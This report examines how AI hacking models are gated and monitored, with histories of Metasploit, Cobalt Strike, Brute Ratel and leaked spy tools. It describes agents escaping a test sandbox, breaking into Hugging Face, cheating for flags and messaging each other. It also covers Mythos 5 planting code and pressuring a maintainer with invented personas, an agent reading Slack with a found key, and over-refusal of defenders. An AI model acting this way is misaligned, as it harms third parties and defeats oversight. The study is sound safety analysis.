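The hardest thing to establish is whether the target belongs to the user. OpenAI (2026) described a case from July in which even professional testers got this wrong. The AI security company Irregular gave OpenAI models a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told them they had no internet access. A configuration mistake gave them access anyway, and the fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, which it treated as part of the exercise. A classifier that saw only the name could not have distinguished the real site from the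 fictional target either.

Developers could ask users for proof that they are entitled to test a system. Companies that issue security certificates for websites check applicants by having them place a code on the site. The same check would work for the hospital group's public website, but less well for an internal machine, a rented cloud server or a system that belongs to a tester's client. It also proves only that the user controls the system, so an intruder who had already broken in could pass. In May OpenAI wrote that expanding access responsibly would require stronger confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

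Next, the request may pass through a *blocking classifier*, a separate model that stops requests or outputs it classifies as harmful. In May, OpenAI's safeguards for ordinary vetted users still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, techniques for staying hidden in a system, and attacks on third-party systems. A classifier can often detect the first three from the request itself, but it can't detect an attack on a third party's system without information about who owns the target.

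In the React example from OpenAI's published comparison of three access levels, the request for a live attack contained a placeholder web address and no evidence of permission. One model refused and another complied, although both received the same information about the target. In August, OpenAI showed that only GPT-5.6-Cyber, of the four set-ups it compared, would write a tool to read a browser's stored cookies without triggering a Mac's permission prompts. The request did not identify the Mac's owner. In both examples, OpenAI relies on trust in the user in place of evidence about the target. This is defensible if the vetting is good, but a mistake in the vetting affects every later request.

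OpenAI advises customers to do security work in an isolated environment, away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to set permissions that match the authorised scope. If the hospital group's network lets the model reach only the booking server, the model can't attack the payment company unless it also defeats the network's defences. Restricting access this way is probably the best protection against a model straying outside its scope, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But a test of a live server can't be completely isolated, and the customer decides what the model can reach.

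OpenAI also offers *auto-review*, in which a second model checks, before it runs, any action that needs extra permission. In August the company was "strongly encouraging" Daybreak customers to use auto-review instead of giving the model full access, which suggests full access was still common.

Because the model runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can log what the tester asked for and what the model did. Johnson reported that GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something high-risk. The log is good evidence of misuse through the model, but much weaker evidence if the tester copies the finished exploit to a laptop and runs it against the payment company. OpenAI would then have a record only of an apparently legitimate exploit for the booking server.

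A human reviewer can do things the classifier can't, such as telephone the hospital group and ask to see written permission. But reviewers mostly see what the monitoring flags, and an agent can do a lot while they read. For its own work with Astra, OpenAI has monitors that read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt the activity. OpenAI can also suspend a user's account, which prevents further requests, but the user keeps any exploits they already have.

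### The Hugging Face break-in

In the best-known failure of 2026, models exceeded their limits without a dishonest user. In July, OpenAI was testing several of its models on the ExploitGym benchmark. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers it uses in its products. The models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

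OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause of the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents had found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They rarely gave up. Most had already cheated to get the flag that is supposed to prove success, but some had read that ExploitGym also checks for the intended vulnerability, so they kept looking for a full solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, and the break-in didn't improve their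 scores.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to looking for a solution. Another paused over the same problem, and a different agent told it to go ahead. Stating the scope clearly is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a model can recognise a limit and still cross it.

Human oversight failed too. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. When a related fault caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant those signs were. The security team made repairs and testing resumed. The worst activity came afterwards, so better logging would not have helped much unless someone had also passed on the warning.

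OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The company locked away the research model's weights, tightened the isolation of its test environments and restricted their internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* divides the longer-term plan into containment, monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and incident response. One of the more useful changes requires models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff can use them widely.

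### The UK test of Mythos 5

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, during a hacking exercise it ran 122 times on simulated networks with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

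AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so no model broke out of a closed environment this time. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but did not explain what they could and couldn't do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up also made the task look impossible within the scope, but this can't fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

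Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs in which a model overstepped. It had 43 runs in total, so it overstepped in about one in five. This rate is rough because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, but then stopped everything within about an hour. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time instead of having it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks to confirm that each task can be solved in the intended way. OpenAI began reviewing how it agrees scope, internet access and stopping rules with outside testers.

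AISI pointed out that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested. That is less reassuring about approved defenders, who get Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A security team that gives Mythos a hard target and an open internet connection would come closer to AISI's test conditions than an ordinary user would.

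### How often the models stay in scope

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test for this kind of behaviour, which it describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Researchers take some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hide a second flag in a *honeypot*, a decoy outside the assigned target. Breaking into the decoy takes skill, but it is easier than the assigned task. The model passes if it leaves the decoy alone, however often it fails the assigned tasks.

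OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope in 99.93% of honeypot runs, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. Those runs left out the standing instructions that the model has when customers use it. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope in every run.

At a failure rate of 0.07%, a million runs would produce about 700 attacks on the decoy, compared with about 55,000 at the predecessor's rate. OpenAI chose these tasks to be as tempting as possible, so these figures can't be used to predict what would happen in a million ordinary uses. But a busy service could reach a million runs, and outside the laboratory the target might belong to a real company.

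The perfect score also leaves some room for failure. To get 99.93%, OpenAI must have done at least about 1,300 runs, since a single failure in fewer would have produced a lower score. If it did 1,300 runs with the standing instructions and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.23%, or 2,300 in a million, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs). More runs would lower that limit.

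I would be more worried about what the test leaves out.

The honeypot runs cover two planted services in one kind of exercise, and OpenAI warns that they provide limited evidence about other tasks. According to Johnson, OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation meant to mimic the Hugging Face incident. If that simulation resembled the honeypot test, the model's score partly reflects practice on a similar task.

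The results for Astra, the general model from which OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber, are more informative in this respect. OpenAI did not build honeypot exercises into Astra's training, and it wrote the table's tests of refusals and warnings after training finished.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the decoy during very hard ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by auto-review | 5% | 0% |
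| Tried to get round a warning or an access barrier in office work | 64% | 19% |
| Overstepped seriously in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first three rows come from runs at the highest reasoning effort, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Sol's 55.4% is far worse than the 5.5% implied for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol, so the two announcements probably used different settings. The last row is closest to everyday use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It found 34 by Astra. In one, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and without asking, it read Slack messages using a secret key it had found.

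Astra left OpenAI's decoy alone every time, but AISI's test of the same model gives the strongest reason not to rely on that honeypot score. AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%), sometimes by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs.

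Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, which it was, so it might be more careful with real targets. AISI is still investigating this. Meanwhile, the drop from 60 runs to 2 suggests that a hospital group should spell out what is forbidden as well as what is allowed. Even at the lower rate, a million runs would produce 4,000 violations, so the group should also restrict the network.

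### Legitimate work that gets refused

Any control that depends on judging a request will sometimes block legitimate work. When OpenAI launched its access programme in February, it warned that while it was still adjusting its classifiers, they might affect security professionals.

OpenAI's completion rates are still the best published measurements, and even GPT-5.6-Cyber did not complete one in twenty advanced requests. But these rates don't measure how often the system wrongly blocks legitimate requests, because OpenAI chose requests that would be dangerous from the wrong person, and refusing most of them to the public may be right. It would be better to sample real requests from verified defenders, have independent experts decide which were legitimate, and count how many of those the system blocked.

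How much a refusal matters depends on when it happens. A researcher with a month to study a browser can rephrase the request or write the code herself. A hospital can't wait long while someone is breaking into its network, yet OpenAI asks users who are mistakenly blocked to send its support staff the exact message, the time and a description of the task. An approved user may also be refused because a colleague forgot to switch Daybreak on.

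Defenders who can't get help from a hosted model can use open-source models instead. Hugging Face's team used them to investigate the July break-in, and OpenAI brought the company into its trusted access programme only afterwards. Refusals may have had nothing to do with the team's choice of models. But if hosted models refuse too many requests, some security work will move to models whose developers can't monitor it, and the controls will cover fewer people.

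### Client secrets in the logs

Monitoring poses a different problem for professional testers who have promised their clients confidentiality, because the record of a penetration test can include a client's source code, passwords and a list of unfixed flaws.

Such records became the subject of a public dispute after OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members in late October that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", including to strengthen safeguards against misuse. The change would apply even to people who had opted out of sharing their data. Johnson reported that many were angry because they feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that would compete with their businesses.

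Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that the company had clarified the policy. He said members could still opt out of having their Daybreak sessions used for training, and that OpenAI would use the data it collected to prevent abuse, not to train models on defenders' work.

The clarification addresses the fear of competition but not confidentiality. A client whose unpatched flaws are in the log may not care whether OpenAI uses them for training or for safety, since another company holds them either way. Testers could reduce the problem by telling clients in advance which AI provider will keep records of the work and removing passwords and patient data from anything they give the model. Developers could state how long they keep each kind of record and who can read it. If a client still objects, the testing firm would have to do that job without the model or find a provider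 that can check for misuse without keeping the content.

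## What happened when earlier hacking tools were sold or given away?

Security companies were deciding who should have hacking tools long before anyone trained an AI model to hack. In 2003 HD Moore, a security researcher, began giving Metasploit to anyone who wanted it. Raphael Mudge developed Cobalt Strike in 2012 and sold it only to buyers his company had checked. Criminals came to rely on both tools. The checks on Cobalt Strike's buyers kept some people out, but a gang with money could get round them. Several of the methods for doing so would also work against the access programmes for AI models.

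### Metasploit, free to everyone

Metasploit is a library of exploits that share one set of controls. The user picks an exploit, which gets into the target, and a *payload*, the code that runs once the exploit has worked. One early payload let the user watch and control the target's screen.

In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalled starting Metasploit while working as a penetration tester at a small firm, because public exploits were of little use in the job. To attack something like the clinic's booking program, a tester has to know how many extra characters will fit and which ones the program rejects. Public exploits often left this out, and many came with obsolete payloads. Metasploit's developers rewrote each exploit to a common standard so that other people could adapt it.

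The first version, in October 2003, had 11 exploits, and most people who responded told Moore it was a terrible idea or badly made. Version 2, six months later, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads. Experienced exploit writers now dismissed it as a tool for "script kiddies", novices who run attacks they don't understand.

Moore also objected that researchers had begun selling their findings to companies, which kept them for paying customers. In *The mind of HD Moore*, he told Roberts that CERT, a body that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities, had let some customers buy information in advance, and that someone used it to make an exploit. "Partial disclosure never works," Moore concluded, because it favours whichever groups the discloser trusts. Anthropic's choice of launch partners for Mythos Preview is open to the same objection.

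In an interview with Computerwoche, Moore said network administrators used the tool to justify installing patches, programmers to check that their patches worked, and security companies to test their own products. For example, a clinic's IT manager who wants to take the booking server down for repairs can make the case much faster by using the tool to open a patient's file in front of the director. Moore wanted people to be able to do this without expert knowledge. Dark Reading's *HD Moore Unplugged* described plans for a version that would help any administrator judge whether a flaw needed patching.

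Rapid7, a security company, bought Metasploit in October 2009 and kept the code open. The project had about 33,000 users at the time and 200,000 to 300,000 a month within a year or two, by Moore's recollection in Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019). (The first figure comes from the project's code repository and the second from downloads, so the growth is only approximate.)

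### Cobalt Strike, for approved buyers

Cobalt Strike is mainly for use after a break-in. The user installs a small program called Beacon on a computer inside the target's network. Beacon contacts a server that the user controls and carries out instructions from it, such as exploring the network or copying files. Red teams use Cobalt Strike to test whether a client's security staff would notice a real intruder.

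The company now called Fortra bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. In its compliance statement, Fortra acknowledges that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates". Fortra checks its buyers because a tool this similar to malware can be used in real attacks.

Fortra screens every order and trial request for signs of deceit. It checks foreign applicants against US sanctions lists and considers whether the applicant has a plausible use for the tool. The trial version is worse at evading defences than the full product. Files generated by a licensed copy carry a customer identifier, so a file left on a victim's computer may lead investigators to the buyer.

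These checks sometimes worked well. Strategic Cyber, Mudge's company, once received a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department, sent from a genuine government email address. The staff didn't doubt the organisation but couldn't see why a small police department would need Cobalt Strike, so they refused. A few days later, the same address sent an oddly written reply under the name "Minolta Copier". Someone had apparently broken into the department's networked photocopier and applied from its email account. The applicant would probably have passed a check of identity alone.

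Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang (ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays), took a more expensive route in 2021, spending $60,000 over several months to get a valid Cobalt Strike licence. Krebs on Security (2022) reconstructed the purchase from the gang's leaked chats. About half the money seems to have covered the licence, and the other half went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for Conti. Vetting therefore roughly doubled the price and caused some delay. That might have stopped a buyer with little money, but Conti took in at least $180 million that year.

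Most criminals didn't need to buy a licence because they used *cracked* copies, from which somebody had removed the licence check. By 2019 most of the Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked versions or using cracked licence keys, according to the blog post *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019). The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against organised crime, dates the spread of pirated copies to the mid-2010s and says the software's own training guides and videos made them usable by criminals with little skill or money.

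Attacks with cracked copies did considerable harm. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* names the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's health service among the victims. It connects the ransomware families that used the copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Some of these attacks delayed chemotherapy. Microsoft also saw hackers working in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

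### The campaign against cracked copies

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share threat information, to disrupt the criminals' infrastructure. The companies had argued, among other things, that the criminals were infringing their copyright. Moore could hardly have used that argument, because Metasploit's licence lets anyone copy it.

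The campaign targeted the connection between Beacon and its server. The companies identified servers running cracked copies and notified the internet providers that hosted them. Once a provider took a server offline, the criminals lost contact with the computers they had infected through it. But they still had the software and could set it up on another server. Microsoft expected them to try and called the action "not one and done".

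Police joined in on a larger scale in the last week of June 2024. The National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus with forces from six other countries and support from Europol. The operation targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of those instances (86%) were offline by the end of the week. Preparation took more than two and a half years, during which companies shared almost 1.2 million technical indicators of malicious activity.

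In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years, and that the partners had seized more than 200 web domains. The average time from spotting a server to taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) attributes much of the speed to automating the work of identifying servers and notifying their hosts.

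An 80% fall is impressive if the count is sound, but Fortra gave neither the starting number nor its method of counting. The number would also have fallen if criminals had hidden their servers better or switched tools. There were signs of switching as the campaign began. In the spring of 2023, the security company Sophos was detecting Sliver, a free alternative, about as often as Cobalt Strike and sometimes more often.

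Cobalt Strike also continued to appear in serious attacks. The DFIR Report's *Fake Zoom Ends in BlackSuit Ransomware* (2025) describes an intrusion that began when someone installed a fake copy of Zoom. Nine days later the intruders brought in Cobalt Strike and a newer rival, Brute Ratel, and they eventually put ransomware on every Windows system. Its *From a Single Click* (September 2025) describes an intruder with the same two tools who kept intermittent access to a network for nearly two months.

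### Brute Ratel and the front companies

Chetan Nayak, a former red teamer at the security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant, had been selling Brute Ratel since December 2020. It does much the same job as Cobalt Strike, with more emphasis on evading the software that watches for intruders. Nayak insisted that criminals could not pirate or abuse it in the same way.

Criminals still got hold of licences, although accounts differ on how. Vitali Kremez, who ran the threat-intelligence company AdvIntel, said that former members of Conti had set up fake American companies to pass the checks. Nayak blamed a leak by a disgruntled employee. SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers* reports both explanations. Vetting would have failed in either case, because the seller would have approved either a fake company or a real buyer whose employee leaked the licence.

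At first Nayak could revoke misused licences. But on 13 September 2022 an unknown person uploaded a complete copy of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a site where researchers share suspicious files. A Russian-speaking group called Molecules then removed the licence check, after which Nayak could no longer switch off the copies in circulation, according to SC Media's *Brute Ratel post-exploitation kit shared in hacking forums*. BushidoToken (2022), in *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground*, found the cracked version on at least five of the busiest crime forums within weeks and warned that ransomware gangs would soon use it.

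Criminals mostly didn't switch to Brute Ratel after it was uploaded, at least in the following months. Gallagher, in *The Phantom Menace*, searched Sophos's records of attacks on its customers from September 2022 to March 2023. Excluding tests and simulations, Brute Ratel appeared fewer than 20 times, while Cobalt Strike appeared thousands of times. Gallagher suggested several reasons. Security companies could also study the uploaded copy, and they quickly updated their products to catch it. Criminals complained about the interface, and cracked Cobalt Strike was free and still worked. Nayak's efforts to protect later versions may also have helped, by limiting them to criminals who could hide behind a front company.

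Other makers have tried stricter vetting. *Nighthawk* explains how MDSec, a British testing firm, sells its own tool of this kind. MDSec asks who ultimately owns each buyer, meets most of them by video and rejects more applicants than it accepts. It sells at least three licences at a time, which excludes individuals and very small teams and has drawn public criticism. Customers who insist on a trial use a copy on MDSec's own machines, because a trial copy on a customer's computer is one of the most likely ways for a tool to leak. Every copy sold is unique, so MDSec can trace a leak to its source. The firm said it had seen no abuse, but admitted that hackers can crack any licensing system.

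A vetted customer can still leak a tool. Shellter, a commercial product that helps a red team's programs get past antivirus software, had gone more than two years without a known leak of the version sold to vetted customers. Then a company that had recently bought licences leaked its copy. Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* reports that criminals used it from April 2025 to spread programs that steal passwords and other data. The makers released an update to fix the problem, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Leaked Shellter Tool* (2025).

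### Should anyone publish these tools?

Security professionals have argued for decades over whether to publish offensive tools openly so that defenders benefit too, an option that might seem better when vetting fails this badly. The argument became especially heated in 2019, when Andrew Thompson of Mandiant wrote that the unrestricted release of offensive tools had "no viable justification".

Thompson's best point is that a gang has to pay for a new tool when defenders learn to recognise one it wrote for itself, but loses nothing when they catch a free one. Free tools also make an attack easier to deny, because investigators can't tell much about an intruder from a program that thousands of people use. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) lists both advantages among the arguments against publication. TechRadar's *Security community tools help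 intruders* reports that Richard Bejtlich, another security specialist, expected intruders to go on using tools that testers and researchers had released.

Moore argued that skilled attackers can already do these things, so a public tool mostly helps defenders catch up. Moore also believed that publicity forces companies to fix their products, and in July 2006 published a new browser flaw every day to pressure browser makers. Moore later said that "for the most part, it worked".

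*Misconceptions* adds that popular tools are easy to detect, so attackers who use them save time but are more likely to get caught. Its main example is Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers. Criminals and spies adopted Mimikatz after its author published it, but security companies learned to counter it. In *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Miessler quotes one reply to the critics, which was that state hackers without a free tool would write one that nobody recognised.

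The two sides disagree partly because they have different attackers and defenders in mind. Withholding Metasploit from a foreign intelligence service achieves little because the service can write its own tools, but a small gang may not be able to. A bank that studies each new tool may gain from its publication, while a clinic that installs patches twice a year is exposed to the attacks and doesn't benefit.

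Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, thought neither side had much research behind it and tried to supply some in 2020. *The OST map* describes how he identified distinctive patterns in the code of open-source offensive tools, then searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. The study covered 129 tools, according to Information Security Buzz (2020), and looked for users ranging from minor criminals to state hackers. The resulting map links many of the tools to groups that reused them.

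That supports Thompson's claim that publication saves attackers work. But reusing code can also expose the people who do it. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that Intezer searched for one borrowed component and found tools that almost no security product had detected. The tools belonged to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

Gallagher's figures from Sophos are also inconclusive. The attack tools that Sophos detected most often in early 2023 were PowerSploit and Empire, both free and open. It also detected Meterpreter, Metasploit's best-known payload, far more often than Cobalt Strike, which made up about 20% of the attack tools Sophos recognised by signature in the first quarter. So Sophos detected free tools more often than the leading restricted one, even after years of piracy. But free tools are the easiest to detect, so the figures can't separate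 how often criminals use a tool from how often they get caught with it.

Neither study measures whether publication increases the number of attacks or speeds up patching. Moore's verdict on the browser campaign is a participant's impression. A better test would match flaws that have a published exploit with similar flaws that don't, then track attacks and patches for both groups. This would be difficult because researchers tend to write exploits for the flaws that attackers also find most attractive. The length of the test would also matter, since publishing an exploit could cause many attacks in the first month and still leave everyone safer after a year.

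Attackers clearly reuse public tools, but nobody can tell from this evidence how many of the attacks would have happened without them. Moore's argument is strongest for techniques that many attackers already know, and much weaker for a capability that only a few states could build themselves. The best offensive models are closer to the second case.

### From tools to models

Defenders used to have some time to respond after a technique was published, because an inexperienced attacker had to study it, build a test system and fix mistakes before using it. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's teams that simulate attacks, argues in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that AI models are removing this delay. Fussell had thought the benefits of sharing usually outweighed the harm, but now expects the most advanced work to move into private groups. Newcomers would then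 find it harder to learn, and security companies that build their detections from public research would have to find partners.

This history is most useful to AI developers for showing how criminals got past vetting. They set up front companies, paid real companies to apply, broke into approved customers' accounts or waited for customers to be careless. Anthropic's requirement that small testing firms be at least a year old and document recent work would stop a hastily invented company, but not an established firm that applied on a gang's behalf for money, as one did for Conti. The photocopier case suggests that reviewers should ask why an applicant needs the model, even when the identity documents are good.

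When vetting fails, developers that host their AI systems have a great advantage over Fortra. Conti could run Cobalt Strike on its own servers, where Fortra couldn't watch. A gang that got into Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber through a front company would have to send every request to the developer, which could notice the pattern and close the account the same day. The gang couldn't remove a licence check, because the program wouldn't be on its computers. If investigators later recovered an exploit from a victim, a developer that had kept its records could search them for the account that requested it. MDSec gets some of the same protection by hosting its trials.

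If someone copied the model's weights, police would find misuse harder to disrupt than they did with Cobalt Strike. Operation Morpheus was possible because thousands of criminals were using the same recognisable program, and because Beacon has to contact a server on the internet. *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023), an item in a SANS security newsletter, notes that criminals who share tools to save money make this sort of disruption easier. A copied model could write its exploits on a private machine that no victim's computer contacts, so police would have no equivalent of the 690 addresses to look for.

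Brute Ratel has a fixed set of functions, and one leaked archive was enough for security companies to update their products. They couldn't do the same with a copied AI model, because it can write a different program for each target, with no signature in common. Studying the model's weights would not produce a list of those programs. A copied model could also look for new flaws, whereas Metasploit's exploits lose value as people install patches.

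Defenders could still detect what the intruder does after getting in. In the two-month intrusion that The DFIR Report described, the intruder took passwords from a backup server and later scanned the network for other machines. Software that watches for such behaviour can raise an alarm whether a person or an AI wrote the code. BushidoToken recommended this approach for Brute Ratel because blocking known files was already inadequate against it.

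A large model also needs far more computing power than Cobalt Strike, so many small gangs could not run a stolen copy themselves, but they might be able to rent access to one. Criminals already rent out Cobalt Strike as a service, at prices that started at $5,000 in 2023.

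## What happened when offensive tools were stolen or leaked?

Spy agencies and their suppliers have stronger tools than Cobalt Strike and don't offer them to the public, but thieves have still taken tools from an Italian spyware company, two American intelligence agencies, a security firm and a defence contractor. One of these thefts contributed to billions of dollars of damage. In another case, neither the victim nor the US government had found any harm in the days after the theft became public.

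### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments a program for spying on phones and computers. On 5 July 2015 an intruder known as Phineas Fisher took over the company's Twitter account and posted a link to about 400 gigabytes of its files, including emails, contracts, the program's source code and several zero-days. According to an account Fisher later published, the intruder got in through a flaw in a device at the edge of the company's network, then found unprotected backups that contained an administrator's password. Fisher estimated that the break-in took about 100 hours of work.

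The company told its customers to stop using the program, but it couldn't take back the zero-days. One was in Flash, a plug-in that many browsers then used to play video. Within about two days, criminals had added this zero-day to exploit kits, which attack people who visit a booby-trapped website. Adobe, which made Flash, patched the flaw on 8 July. Two more Flash flaws from the same files remained unpatched until 14 July.

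Nobody seems to have added up the damage, and some of it came long after the leaks. In 2020 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found spies targeting diplomats with a program that hides in a computer's start-up software. The spies had built the program from Hacking Team's leaked code.

### The NSA's tools and EternalBlue

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. Reuters reported that an NSA employee or contractor had left some of them on a remote computer about three years earlier and had soon admitted it. It also reported that the agency did not warn the companies whose products the tools attacked. Harold Martin, a contractor who had spent years taking secret files home, received a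 nine-year prison sentence, though prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the group.

One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an intruder run code on another machine in the network without a password or anyone clicking on anything. The NSA had kept the flaw secret for its own use. The Washington Post reported that the agency told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

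WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, estimated that the trusts cancelled 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Worldwide estimates are much rougher. Cyence, which models cyber risk for insurers, first estimated $4 billion, then $8 billion two months later.

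NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It posed as ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired an official estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. It isn't clear how much of that damage to attribute to the NSA's tools, because NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit but also collected passwords from each infected computer. One unpatched machine could therefore let it into many patched ones.

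WannaCry's worm could not break into computers that had the March patch. The infected English hospitals were running unpatched or unsupported copies of Windows. Microsoft publicly released an emergency patch for some of the oldest versions only after the attack had begun.

Others can also copy a tool when its holder uses it. The American security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt them from traces of an NSA attack.

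### Vault 7

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how he stole the centre's archive. In March 2016, after a dispute with another developer, managers moved him to a different branch. He then used his administrator privileges to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. The CIA noticed, warned him and took those privileges away from all the developers. But Schulte had already secretly opened an administrator session, which still worked. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his privileges, copy the backups and delete hundreds of log files.

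He sent the files to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents. It began releasing them on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7 and had made 26 disclosures by November. Fortune (2024) reported that the files showed how the CIA hacked Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices.

WikiLeaks published mostly manuals and limited source code, which may be why nothing like WannaCry followed. Manuals can still help an attacker. Cisco's engineers read the first batch and found a serious flaw in more than 300 models of the company's network equipment. The leak also exposed old operations. Symantec matched the documents to a group it had seen attack at least 40 targets in 16 countries.

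Prosecutors said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff at risk. Judge Jesse Furman doubted that anyone would ever know the full extent of the damage, and sentenced Schulte to 40 years, most of it for the leak. (The rest was for possessing child sexual abuse images.)

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the centre's day-to-day security practices "woefully lax". Developers shared administrator passwords, and no effective controls stopped them from copying files to removable drives. Most of the sensitive tools were not kept apart from one another. Nobody monitored users' activity on the network, so the task force could only estimate that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

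The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks never got the archive's "Gold" folder, which contained the finished versions of the tools. The folder had better protection than the rest, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy.

### FireEye

On 8 December 2020 the American security company FireEye (2020) announced that state-sponsored intruders had stolen the tools its red team used to test its clients' security. The intruders got in through a tampered update to SolarWinds's network-management software, which also let them into several US government departments. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye discovered the break-in after its security staff asked an employee about a second phone registered to his account and he said it wasn't his.

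With the announcement, FireEye published hundreds of countermeasures, which it had already shared with other companies and government agencies. Most were patterns that common security programs could use to recognise the stolen tools. FireEye also listed the flaws that people needed to patch to make the tools less effective. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, passed on the countermeasures in its alert *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) and said it had no reports so far of anyone misusing the tools. FireEye hadn't seen any misuse either.

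The tools contained no zero-days, which probably did most to limit the harm because defenders could patch every flaw the tools exploited. The tools also relied on methods that other red teams already used and documented, and FireEye had previously given many of the tools away. The countermeasures probably helped too, as updates to security products later did with Brute Ratel.

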